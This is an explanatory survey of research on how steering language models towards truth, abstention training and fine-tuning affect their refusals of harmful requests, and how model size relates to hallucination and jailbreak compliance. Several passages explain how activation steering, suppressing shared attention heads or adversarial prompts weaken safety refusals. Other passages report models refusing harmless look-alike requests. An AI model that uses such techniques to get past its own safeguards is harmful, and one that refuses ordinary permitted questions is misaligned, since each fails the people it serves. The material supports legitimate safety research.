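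## How truthfulness and safeguards affect each other

The general-skill tests that Chen and colleagues ran on their more factual models contained no harmful requests, so a model could pass them all and still be more likely than before to help with something dangerous. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found this side effect in a model they had steered towards true answers, in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. Safeguards can also affect factual answers, because safety training and outside filters sometimes block harmless questions.

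### Steering Llama 3 towards the truth

Mahmoud and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first tried two existing methods. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the output of selected attention heads, and TruthX edits a compressed form of the model's activity. Both made answers on TruthfulQA more accurate, but they also raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complied with.

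They then built a simpler tool by fine-tuning a tiny add-on to the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. This gave them a single direction that pushes the model towards falsehoods, or towards the truth when applied in reverse. The table shows the results in per cent. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful requests and StrongReject about 300, and a separate model judged whether each response was unsafe.

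| Strength towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At full strength, the model complied with about three in four AdvBench requests, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before. Refusals mostly held up to a strength of 2, but accuracy had risen by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Between 2 and 3, accuracy rose by another 4.6 points, but AdvBench attack success jumped by 26 points. None of the tested strengths clearly improved truthfulness while leaving refusals intact, though a setting between 2 and 3 might do better.

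The accuracy figures are hard to compare with other TruthfulQA results. Elsewhere in the paper, the unsteered model scores 34.8% on a multiple-choice version of the test, so the 14.4% must come from a different scoring method.

Mahmoud and colleagues also applied Inference-Time Intervention to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The edited models complied with 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, respectively, and with 14%, 24% and 8% of StrongReject requests. The researchers see the same trend as in Llama 3, but they give no figures for the unedited models, so readers cannot tell how much of this compliance the intervention caused.

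### Attention heads that influence both behaviours

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to some attention heads that carry information about both false answers and refusals. In their account, turning these heads down makes the model more truthful but also less likely to refuse.

The researchers found the heads by switching off one at a time and measuring how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. A head's score is the fall in the wrong answer's log-probability minus the fall in the right answer's. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head scores 0.4 and counts as a "hallucination head". Most such heads were in the middle and later layers. The researchers identified "refusal heads" the same way, using a refusal and a harmful response in place of the two answers. Some heads were in both groups,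 and steering towards truth weakened them.

As a test, the researchers took the 20 heads that overlapped most, suppressed them in the unsteered model, and strengthened the heads that did not support refusal. Attack success rose sharply. This fits their account, but the experiment has several gaps:

- They report no comparison with 20 randomly chosen heads. Suppressing any 20 heads might have weakened refusals.
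- They changed two things at once, so the strengthened heads could be responsible for some of the rise.
- They identified the refusal heads from 157 prompts on which steering had already broken the model's refusals. This selection favours heads that steering affects.
- They measured only attack success. If the heads carry both signals, suppressing them should also have made answers more truthful.

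A better test would steer the model towards truth while holding the shared heads at their normal activity. If the account is right, refusals should return and some of the gain in truthfulness should disappear.

### Whether any strong push would do the same

Strong steering pushes a network's activity far outside its range in training, and refusals might be among the first behaviours to fail. Steering in a random direction at the same strength would show how much of the damage is unrelated to truth. Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiment has no such control, but *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random directions can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. So some of the damage probably comes from disturbance alone. A rise to 75% looks too large for that explanation, although the experiments used different models and strengths.

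*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares steering directions that disturb the network equally. In three models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, directions that corresponded to learned features damaged unrelated tasks while random directions did not, so the choice of direction matters as well as the strength. Harmful directions need not be related to truth. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that directions learned from entirely harmless data, such as examples of a particular output format, also weaken refusals by making the model less likely to open its response with a refusal phrase. A direction that makes a model quicker to give a straight answer could have this effect whether or not the answer is true.

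*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise explanation. The researchers steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards a range of traits, including openness, agreement with the user, and hallucination. They also computed each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference in its activity between harmful and harmless requests. They compared this with the direction used to steer towards each trait, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

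In five of the six models, this similarity predicted the effect on safety very well for adversarial prompts, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Steering away from the refusal direction raised attack success, and steering along it lowered it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a 0.1 change in similarity was associated with a change in attack success of about 19 percentage points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 points in the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The smallest model showed no relationship. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to this problem, although the trend rests on one family. The effects on plain harmful requests were much smaller, usually under 15 points.

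The same measure predicted false refusals. The models declined fewer harmless requests when the direction pointed away from refusal, and more when it pointed towards it. The same shift can therefore appear as a gain in helpfulness on one test and a loss of safety on another.

When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the refusal direction, steering's effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Later layers may rebuild the removed part. Refusal may also depend on more than one direction, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) suggests. In its experiments, a single direction was enough to control safety refusals, but several distinct directions worked about equally well, so steering that avoids one of them can still affect refusal through the others.

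Researchers could check whether this geometry explains the Llama 3 result without retraining a model. They would measure the angle between Mahmoud and colleagues' truth direction and the model's refusal direction, then repeat the steering with the overlap removed.

### Results from other attempts to steer against hallucination

The closest thing to a replication is *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025). They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effects on other behaviours, including refusal. In the standard setting, they discarded any steering strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary prompts.

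With this limit in place, successful steering against hallucination generally had small side effects, but its benefits were uneven. Steering against made-up facts improved accuracy by about half in Llama-3.1-8B with two of the methods, but barely helped in the other two models. Without the limit, steering worked better, but the average side effect often more than doubled.

One result does resemble Mahmoud and colleagues' finding. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against faithfulness errors left it more biased and partly willing to comply with harmful requests. The setting had no limit on disturbance, and a program applied the steering only to prompts that resembled a chosen type. This loss of refusals occurred in one of three models, under one kind of steering. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering designed to reduce false refusals mostly preserved refusals of plain harmful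 requests but made models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Steering against hallucination showed similar trends. A developer who tests a steered model only on plain requests could therefore miss the damage.

A different experiment suggests that truthfulness and refusal don't always conflict. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucinated answers. In some runs, they added a "hallucination" direction to the network's activity during this training and removed it afterwards. The idea is that if the added direction already produces the habit, training will do less to build it into the parameters.

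| Model | Attack success without the added direction | Attack success with it, at full strength | Hallucination score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Training the models to hallucinate seems to have weakened their refusals, whereas a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal should have left them intact or made them stronger. Attack success was much lower (8%, 20% and 48%) when the same models were fine-tuned on examples of flattery instead. Adding the direction restored many of the lost refusals although the models still hallucinated most of the time, so refusal can evidently change a lot while hallucination changes little.

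Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their results differed between tests. The Qwen models still complied with at least a quarter of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, even in settings where they had almost stopped complying on the other two tests. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ratings of coherence barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only general skill would have missed the changes in compliance.

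### Admitting ignorance and refusing harm

Steering a model towards true answers and training it to abstain both reduce factual errors, but they may have opposite effects on safety refusals. Son and colleagues used their matched prompts to compare abstention with safety refusal inside six models. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference in the network's activity between prompts the model should decline and their harmless counterparts.

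The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals also correctly classified 80% to 86% of abstention cases, but a probe trained on abstention correctly classified only 58% to 63% of safety refusals, not far above chance.

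The reasons for declining became distinguishable only in the last layers, where the abstention direction favoured words about what is currently available and the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to decline forms before the reason for it. Adding either direction to the network generally made the model decline more harmless prompts, with a strong effect in Llama and only a slight one in Gemma.

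Training a model to say "I don't know" could therefore make it more likely to decline requests in general, which would fit the earlier result that tuning for abstention raised false refusals in two of three models. The order of training also mattered. Models that learned safety refusals before abstention refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of their general skill and many correct answers. The reverse order avoided most of this loss.

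The evidence does not support a general rule that reducing factual errors weakens safeguards. Strong steering towards the truth broke refusals in Llama-3-8B, and similar steering can break them in related models. Milder steering often does not, and abstention training may strengthen them.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a remedy, although they tested it on ordinary fine-tuning and not on steering. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals as well, and they attribute this to the same shared heads. Their method works in four steps:

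1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the output of the attention heads. This is a second network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Find the features that matter most when the model refuses about 200 harmful requests, and those that matter most for 500 wrong answers to harmless questions.
3. Drop any feature on both lists. The remaining refusal features define a "refusal subspace", a set of directions that training should leave alone.
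4. At each training step, remove the part of the update that lies in this subspace.

If g is the update and P(g) is its projection onto the refusal subspace, the method applies g − P(g) to the model. Suppose an update has a component of 3 along a refusal direction and a component of 4 at right angles to it. The method discards the 3 and applies the 4. The model can still learn from the example, but only in directions that don't change the refusal features.

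The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, then tested it on seven sets of questions and the two sets of harmful requests. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to a model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
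|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| LoRA with refusals protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The paper reports an average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning, but the seven scores in that row average 68.7%. The gain over plain fine-tuning is therefore only about 6 points, rather than the reported 19. The corresponding average for Qwen2.5-7B is also wrong, reported as 61.3% when the scores average 70.0%.

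LoRA fine-tuning is the fairer comparison because the new method also uses LoRA. Compared with LoRA alone, the method lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.3 points and cut the number of AdvBench requests Llama answered from about 15 to 3. On Qwen, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and prevented a similarly small number of unsafe answers. The method made Llama slightly more truthful, raising its multiple-choice TruthfulQA score from 34.8% to 36.5%, while LoRA alone lowered it to 33.2%.

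The benefit was much clearer when harmful examples made up 10% of the training data. Llama complied with 55% of AdvBench requests after training with LoRA alone, compared with 4% under the new method, which lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. In this experiment, unlike their others, the researchers also protected randomly chosen features as a control. This reduced attack success only to 40%, so the selected features are related to refusal.

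These results show that a developer can teach a model new material while preserving its refusals. The researchers did not combine the method with strong steering towards truthfulness, so the results do not show whether it would preserve refusals in that case. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for each model, trained here on a billion tokens.

### Safety training that blocks harmless questions

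Safety training can make a model less informative by teaching it to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, and traces such false refusals to the stock sentence that opens most refusals in safety training data, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered afterwards. The harmful requests in the table come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The harmless ones, from XSTest and OKTest, are worded like harmful requests.

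| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2 and 2 | 39 and 41 |
| Reason first, stock refusal at the end | 2 and 4 | 60 and 54 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 and 2 | 48 and 44 |
| Reason only | 2 and 6 | 71 and 60 |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4 and 5 | 80 and 72 |

With the usual format, the model failed to answer about six in ten harmless questions. Removing the stock sentence lowered that to three or four in ten, and giving reasons that named the specific request lowered it further. Safety fell slightly on MaliciousInstruct, where compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Across four tests that include adversarial prompts, however, average attack success was nearly the same, at 20% without the stock sentence and 21% with it.

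The fixed opening seems to make the model refuse harmless questions by tying refusal to individual words. When the researchers added the opening only to training responses about requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, down from 88%. It answered harmless questions containing "kill" or "drug" about as often as before. The researchers also checked which word in each harmless XSTest question most influenced the model's response. After training on reasons alone, that word was relevant to the question's meaning in 78 of 79 cases. After training with the fixed opening, it was relevant in only 7 cases, and in 48 it merely sounded risky.

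Even a harmless fixed opening caused some of the problem. When "Thank you for asking!" replaced the refusal, the model answered only 44% of the look-alikes on one test and 46% on the other. Training on many differently worded refusals raised this to 55% on both tests, still below the result for reasons alone.

Dropping the stock sentence had no consistent effect on general skill. Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.3% to 46.5%, but Mistral-7B's rose from 46.6% to 50.9%, and each model's average over six tests changed by less than a point. The researchers did not check whether the additional answers were true. A model that stops refusing a question about medication, for instance, may answer it wrongly, so reducing false refusals can increase both correct answers and factual errors.

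### Answers from a weaker model

External filters alter a model's answers without changing its parameters. Such filters diverted requests from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks and 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

The share of questions diverted limits the effect on accuracy. If Opus 4.8 were 20 percentage points less accurate than Fable 5 on the diverted 9%, the published accuracy would fall by 1.8 points. If the classifiers blocked those questions instead, it would fall by nearly 6 points, given Fable 5's measured accuracy of 65%.

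Diverting questions from a newer model to Opus 4.8 can also make the newer model look less prone to hallucinate, because Opus 4.8 abstains more readily. Suppose the newer model would answer 65 of 100 questions correctly, get 25 wrong and abstain on 10. A filter diverts nine of these questions, on which the newer model would have given six right answers and two wrong ones, and abstained once. Opus 4.8 gets five right and one wrong, and abstains on three. The newer model's recorded results become 64 right, 24 wrong and 12 abstentions.

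| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversion | 65 | 25 | 10 | 71% | 40 |
| With diversion | 64 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 40 |

Accuracy and the hallucination rate both fall and the net score stays the same, even though nobody has changed what the newer model knows or when it abstains. The published scores measure the service a customer receives, so they are useful to customers but a poor guide to the effect of Fable 5's own training.

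The distortion is greatest on subjects that the filters monitor closely. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to almost 38% of the questions, judging by the gap between Fable 5's scores with and without the older model's help. Before Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, a biologist using Fable 5 would often have received answers from Opus 4.8, with that model's error rate.

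## Whether smaller models make more factual errors

Opus 4.8 is a weaker model than Fable 5, but it abstains more readily, so it does not necessarily give more wrong answers. The same applies to small models, which many people expect to be less factual than large ones. On AA-Omniscience, the number of wrong answers depends on how much a model knows and on how often it answers when it does not know:

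wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − correct answers) × hallucination rate

Suppose a small model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and a large one answers 50 correctly. Both have a hallucination rate of 30%, meaning they give wrong answers to 30% of the questions they don't answer correctly. The small model then gives 27 wrong answers and the large one gives 15. If the small model's rate were 10%, it would give 9.

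### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies to measure how much information the models could store. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program picked these at random, except that the employer determined the place of work, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information the text contained. One bit can specify one of two equally likely options, and a birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. By the researchers' figures, a whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

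When each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. The table applies this result and three less favourable ones to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of LFM3, which Liquid AI released in October 2026.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | about 70 million |
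| The same, with parameters then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | about 25 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | about 35 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times, and seven-eighths of the text is junk | 0.05 | under 2 million |

Ordinary training probably resembles the last row more than the first for most obscure facts, because web text repeats them rarely and surrounds them with junk that has little worth remembering. But when Allen-Zhu and Li put a label at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, the loss caused by junk shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

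They also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has room for 3.4 billion bits, about a quarter of that. This comparison is rough because they estimated the 14 billion from word counts, and real facts are partly predictable, unlike random birthdays.

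### Accuracy rises slowly with size

Doubling a model's parameters roughly doubles the number of facts it can hold but raises its score by much less, because the extra facts are more obscure and come up in fewer questions. Suppose people ask about the 1,000th most popular fact a tenth as often as the 100th, and about the 10,000th a tenth as often as the 1,000th. Learning the 9,000 facts ranked 1,001 to 10,000 would then add only about as many correct answers as learning the 900 ranked 101 to 1,000.

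Real models follow this pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same number of points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. The true relationship is probably looser, because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removed ambiguous questions, but if the more capable reference models were also the larger ones, it also removed evidence against the trend.

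The total number of parameters is the measure of size that matters for knowledge. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among these, total size explained 67% of the variation in Li's results, while the number of parameters in use explained 41%. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model that used less than 9% of its parameters at a time lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity.

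Size predicts accuracy poorly among fairly small models on the current version of AA-Omniscience. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2 billion | 19% | 27% | −3 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 23% | 33% | −2 |
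| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17% | 29% | −6 |

Qwen3.8 has more than six times as many parameters as Nanbeige but got fewer questions right. The published rates imply that both models attempted about 40% of the questions, so Nanbeige did not do better by guessing more. The 36-billion-parameter K2 Horizon had an even lower net score, −11, according to Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5-15B (2026). Exceptions like these are compatible with Li's trend. Li's estimates of model size from accuracy could easily be three times too high or too low, so size predicts knowledge well across a thousandfold range but is a poor guide when models differ only sixfold.

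### Teaching a small model more facts

By the two-bit estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for everything in English Wikipedia. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model answers only 7.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, although Wikipedia contains the answers to most of them. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tried to close this gap by changing how the model studies a text:

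1. The model reads a document and proposes ways to learn it, such as paraphrasing it, putting its events on a timeline or writing quiz questions.
2. It carries out each proposal, which produces many new texts about the same facts.
3. The researchers train the model on these texts, mixed with ordinary pretraining data so that it keeps its other abilities.

They used this to generate a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, then trained the Llama model on the tokens to produce WikiExpert-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

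| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.3 | 29.0 | 7.3 |
| WikiExpert-8B | 68.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama 405B | 82.7 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 82.9 | 40.0 | 24.9 |

WikiExpert beat a model fifty times its size on SimpleQA but lost to it by 10 and 14 points on the other two tests. SimpleQA suits the method because about 80% of its questions have a Wikipedia page among their sources. This can't fully explain the result, because Natural Questions also draws on Wikipedia and WikiExpert gained only two points there. The method probably helps most with facts that ordinary training text rarely repeats, which are the kind SimpleQA tests.

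The two Llama models also show the effect of size more clearly than most comparisons, because they belong to one family. The larger one did better on all three tests. Its lead was proportionally greatest on SimpleQA, where it answered more than twice as many questions correctly. On TriviaQA, the smaller model got nearly two-thirds of the questions right. Someone who asks a small model mainly about well-known facts will therefore notice its limits less often than its SimpleQA score suggests.

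Lin, Berges and colleagues report only how often WikiExpert answers correctly, so their results do not show whether it guesses less when it lacks a fact. Their method also takes a lot of computation compared with looking facts up. In a smaller experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the Wikipedia pages behind the SimpleQA questions, and it answered 66% of those questions correctly. It scored the same without that training when they put the right page in its prompt.

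### A low hallucination rate in a very small model

The hallucination rate follows a quite different pattern from accuracy. Artificial Analysis gives LFM3, which has 1.7 billion parameters, a rate of 8%, and only two models, both from Google's Gemini 4 family, have a lower rate, at 4%. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports the company's own results on the public AA-Omniscience questions, which show how the model gets this low rate. The next table converts them into results per 100 questions.

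| Model | Parameters | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7 | 7 | 86 | 7% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 billion | 9 | 14 | 77 | 16% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 9 | 42 | 49 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 billion | 16 | 73 | 11 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 10 | 25 | 65 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 billion | 13 | 41 | 46 | 47% |

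LFM3 gives few wrong answers because it rarely answers at all. When it does answer, it is right about half the time, and its net score of 0.5 is barely better than it would get by always abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon's similarly low rate of wrong answers is far more impressive because its accuracy is 48%.

LFM3's caution is still useful. Compared with LFM2.5-2.6B, an older and larger model from the same company, it gives about two fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 35 fewer wrong ones. It can also make up for some of its missing knowledge by searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Liquid AI reports that tools raised LFM3's score from 7.2% to 13.9%, while Qwen3.5 9B's rose only from 16.4% to 17.5%. Jackson and colleagues expected cautious models with little knowledge to work well with search, since a model that recognizes a gap can look up the answer.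 Liquid AI's scores are consistent with this but don't test it, because they don't show whether LFM3 searched when it lacked a fact or searched often regardless.

Small models are not necessarily cautious. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a net score of −83 for Liquid AI's earlier LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. A score that low requires at least 83 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the model's hallucination rate was at least 83%.

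Training can also change a model's hallucination rate without changing its size. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, a page that reproduces Liquid AI's description of the model, compares it with its predecessor, which also has 8 billion parameters. The hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%. Liquid AI credits reasoning before answering, more pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, but does not separate their effects.

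Stronger models can improve in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small attempts 53% of the questions, compared with 77% for the earlier Inkling Small. The hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 32% to 34%. The new model gives about 24 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Very large models that guess

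Very large models vary just as widely. The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev) cites AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 28% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion). Both figures are second-hand and date from before Artificial Analysis revised the questions, so GLM-5.2's 28% is not directly comparable with LFM3's 8%. The 66-point gap between the two large models is a fairer comparison because both were tested on the same version.

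The post's own figures are evidence against its conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never learned to say "I don't know" because they are so large. It estimates that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each have one to two trillion parameters, but lists their hallucination rates as 86% and 36%. Neither model's developer has published a parameter count, so this comparison depends on guesswork. GLM-5.2 is not a small model either, with more than 400 times as many parameters as LFM3.

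The post also describes a coding request that was impossible as written. GLM-5.2 pointed out the problem, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used almost ten times as many reasoning tokens and wrote a confident but faulty solution. This illustrates guessing well, but one prompt cannot show that model size caused it.

### Small and large models from one company

Comparing models from the same company removes some, but not all, of the differences in training data and methods. OpenAI's results support the common belief that smaller models make more factual errors. On PersonQA, o4-mini had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, compared with 59% and 33% for the larger o3. OpenAI said it expected this because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

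OpenAI's later test on biographies suggests that knowledge was indeed the main difference, because o4-mini's disadvantage disappeared once both models could browse.

Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern in November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues tested the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 4.1 Opus. Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. Haiku therefore made fewer factual errors, but it also gave fewer than half as many correct answers. The two models came from different releases, so newer training may explain some of the difference.

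The two Qwen3.5 models in Liquid AI's table show how accuracy alone can mislead about which model knows more. The 4.7-billion-parameter model gave 16 correct answers and 73 wrong ones, while the 9.7-billion-parameter model gave 13 correct and 41 wrong. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 18% of the smaller model's were right, compared with 24% of the larger one's. The smaller model probably got its extra correct answers by guessing on questions where the larger one abstained. A test that made both models answer every question would show whether it did.

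### Earlier evidence against larger models

Before these results, some researchers had found that larger models were less reliable. In the TruthfulQA experiments of 2021, larger models repeated more popular misconceptions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided answering, while the larger and more heavily tuned ones much more often gave answers that sounded sensible but were wrong. People who checked the answers frequently missed these errors, even on difficult questions.

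The title names two causes, but readers cannot separate them in the GPT models, because OpenAI's later models were both larger and more heavily trained to be helpful than its early ones. Off-topic replies from early models also counted as avoiding the question, so some of the avoidance that disappeared as models improved was incompetence rather than caution.

Among later models, larger ones do not necessarily guess more. Google does not publish the size of Gemini 4 Argon, but it is almost certainly far larger than most of the models Zhou and co-authors studied, and it rarely guesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reported rate of 94% shows that the older pattern can still appear when a developer does not train a model to avoid guessing.

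## Whether smaller models have weaker safeguards

LFM3 shows that training can make a very small model cautious about facts. Caution about harmful requests is a separate matter, and many small models comply with such requests more often than large ones do. A small model's unsafe answer could have any of three causes:

- The developer gave the model too little safety training, or training of poor quality.
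- The model lacks the ability to recognize that a request is harmful.
- The model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, without the filters that a company can put around a model on its servers.

Small size in itself only makes a model less capable. A developer can still train a small model more thoroughly, and a company that hosts one can filter its output.

### A steep fall in compliance with size

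In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, harassment and computer crime, first in plain words and then inside published adversarial prompts. An AI judge decided whether each reply complied with the request. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with. The last column subtracts the percentage of adversarial requests that drew an incoherent reply.

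| Model | Plain | Adversarial | Shift in log-odds | Adversarial, minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 2.90 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 2.30 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 2.23 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 2.28 | 36.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 1.91 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 2.39 | 38.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0 | 41.0 | 2.39 | 35.2 |
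| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.79 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.06 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8 | 12.0 | 2.01 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (size unpublished) | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.03 | 12.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (size unpublished) | 1.8 | 9.4 | 1.73 | 8.8 |

Whether the smaller model looks more sensitive to adversarial wording depends on how the increase in compliance is measured. In percentage points, Qwen2.5-0.5B looks far more sensitive, because adversarial wording raised its compliance by 59 points, compared with 11 for Qwen2.5-72B. As a ratio, the increase was slightly larger in the 72B model, at sevenfold compared with sixfold. Both measures depend on the starting rate. The small model started at 11.8%, so its compliance could rise at most 8.5-fold before reaching 100%, while the large model started at 1.8% and could rise 55-fold.

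Pal therefore compares odds, which have no upper limit. The odds of compliance are the share of requests a model complies with, divided by the share it does not. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the calculation is:

1. Plain requests: 0.118 / 0.882 = 0.134.
2. Adversarial requests: 0.708 / 0.292 = 2.42.
3. The odds rose by a factor of 2.42 / 0.134, or about 18. The natural logarithm of this factor is 2.90, the shift in log-odds.

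For Qwen2.5-72B, the odds rose by a factor of 7.9, a shift of 2.06. The two models are much closer on this scale than in percentage points, where their shifts were 59 and 11. The six smaller models had an average shift of 2.33, compared with 2.00 for the other six, but this difference may not be real. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies and missed 10% of unsafe ones, the corrected averages would differ by only 0.03.

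Adversarial wording seems to multiply the odds that a model complies by a broadly similar factor, whatever the model's size. Small models comply with many more adversarial requests mainly because they already comply with more plain ones. If the factor were exactly ten for every model, one that complied with 2% of plain requests would comply with 17% of adversarial ones, and one that complied with 12% would comply with 58%. Testing with plain requests therefore ranks models quite well but badly understates how often they will comply with adversarial ones.

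### What else differed between the small and large models

These models differed in more than size. Pal ran the first six in the table on a free cloud computer, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The other six ran on companies' servers, which may have had their own filters. The amount of randomness in word selection also varied between models, and the small Llama models belong to a later release than the large one.

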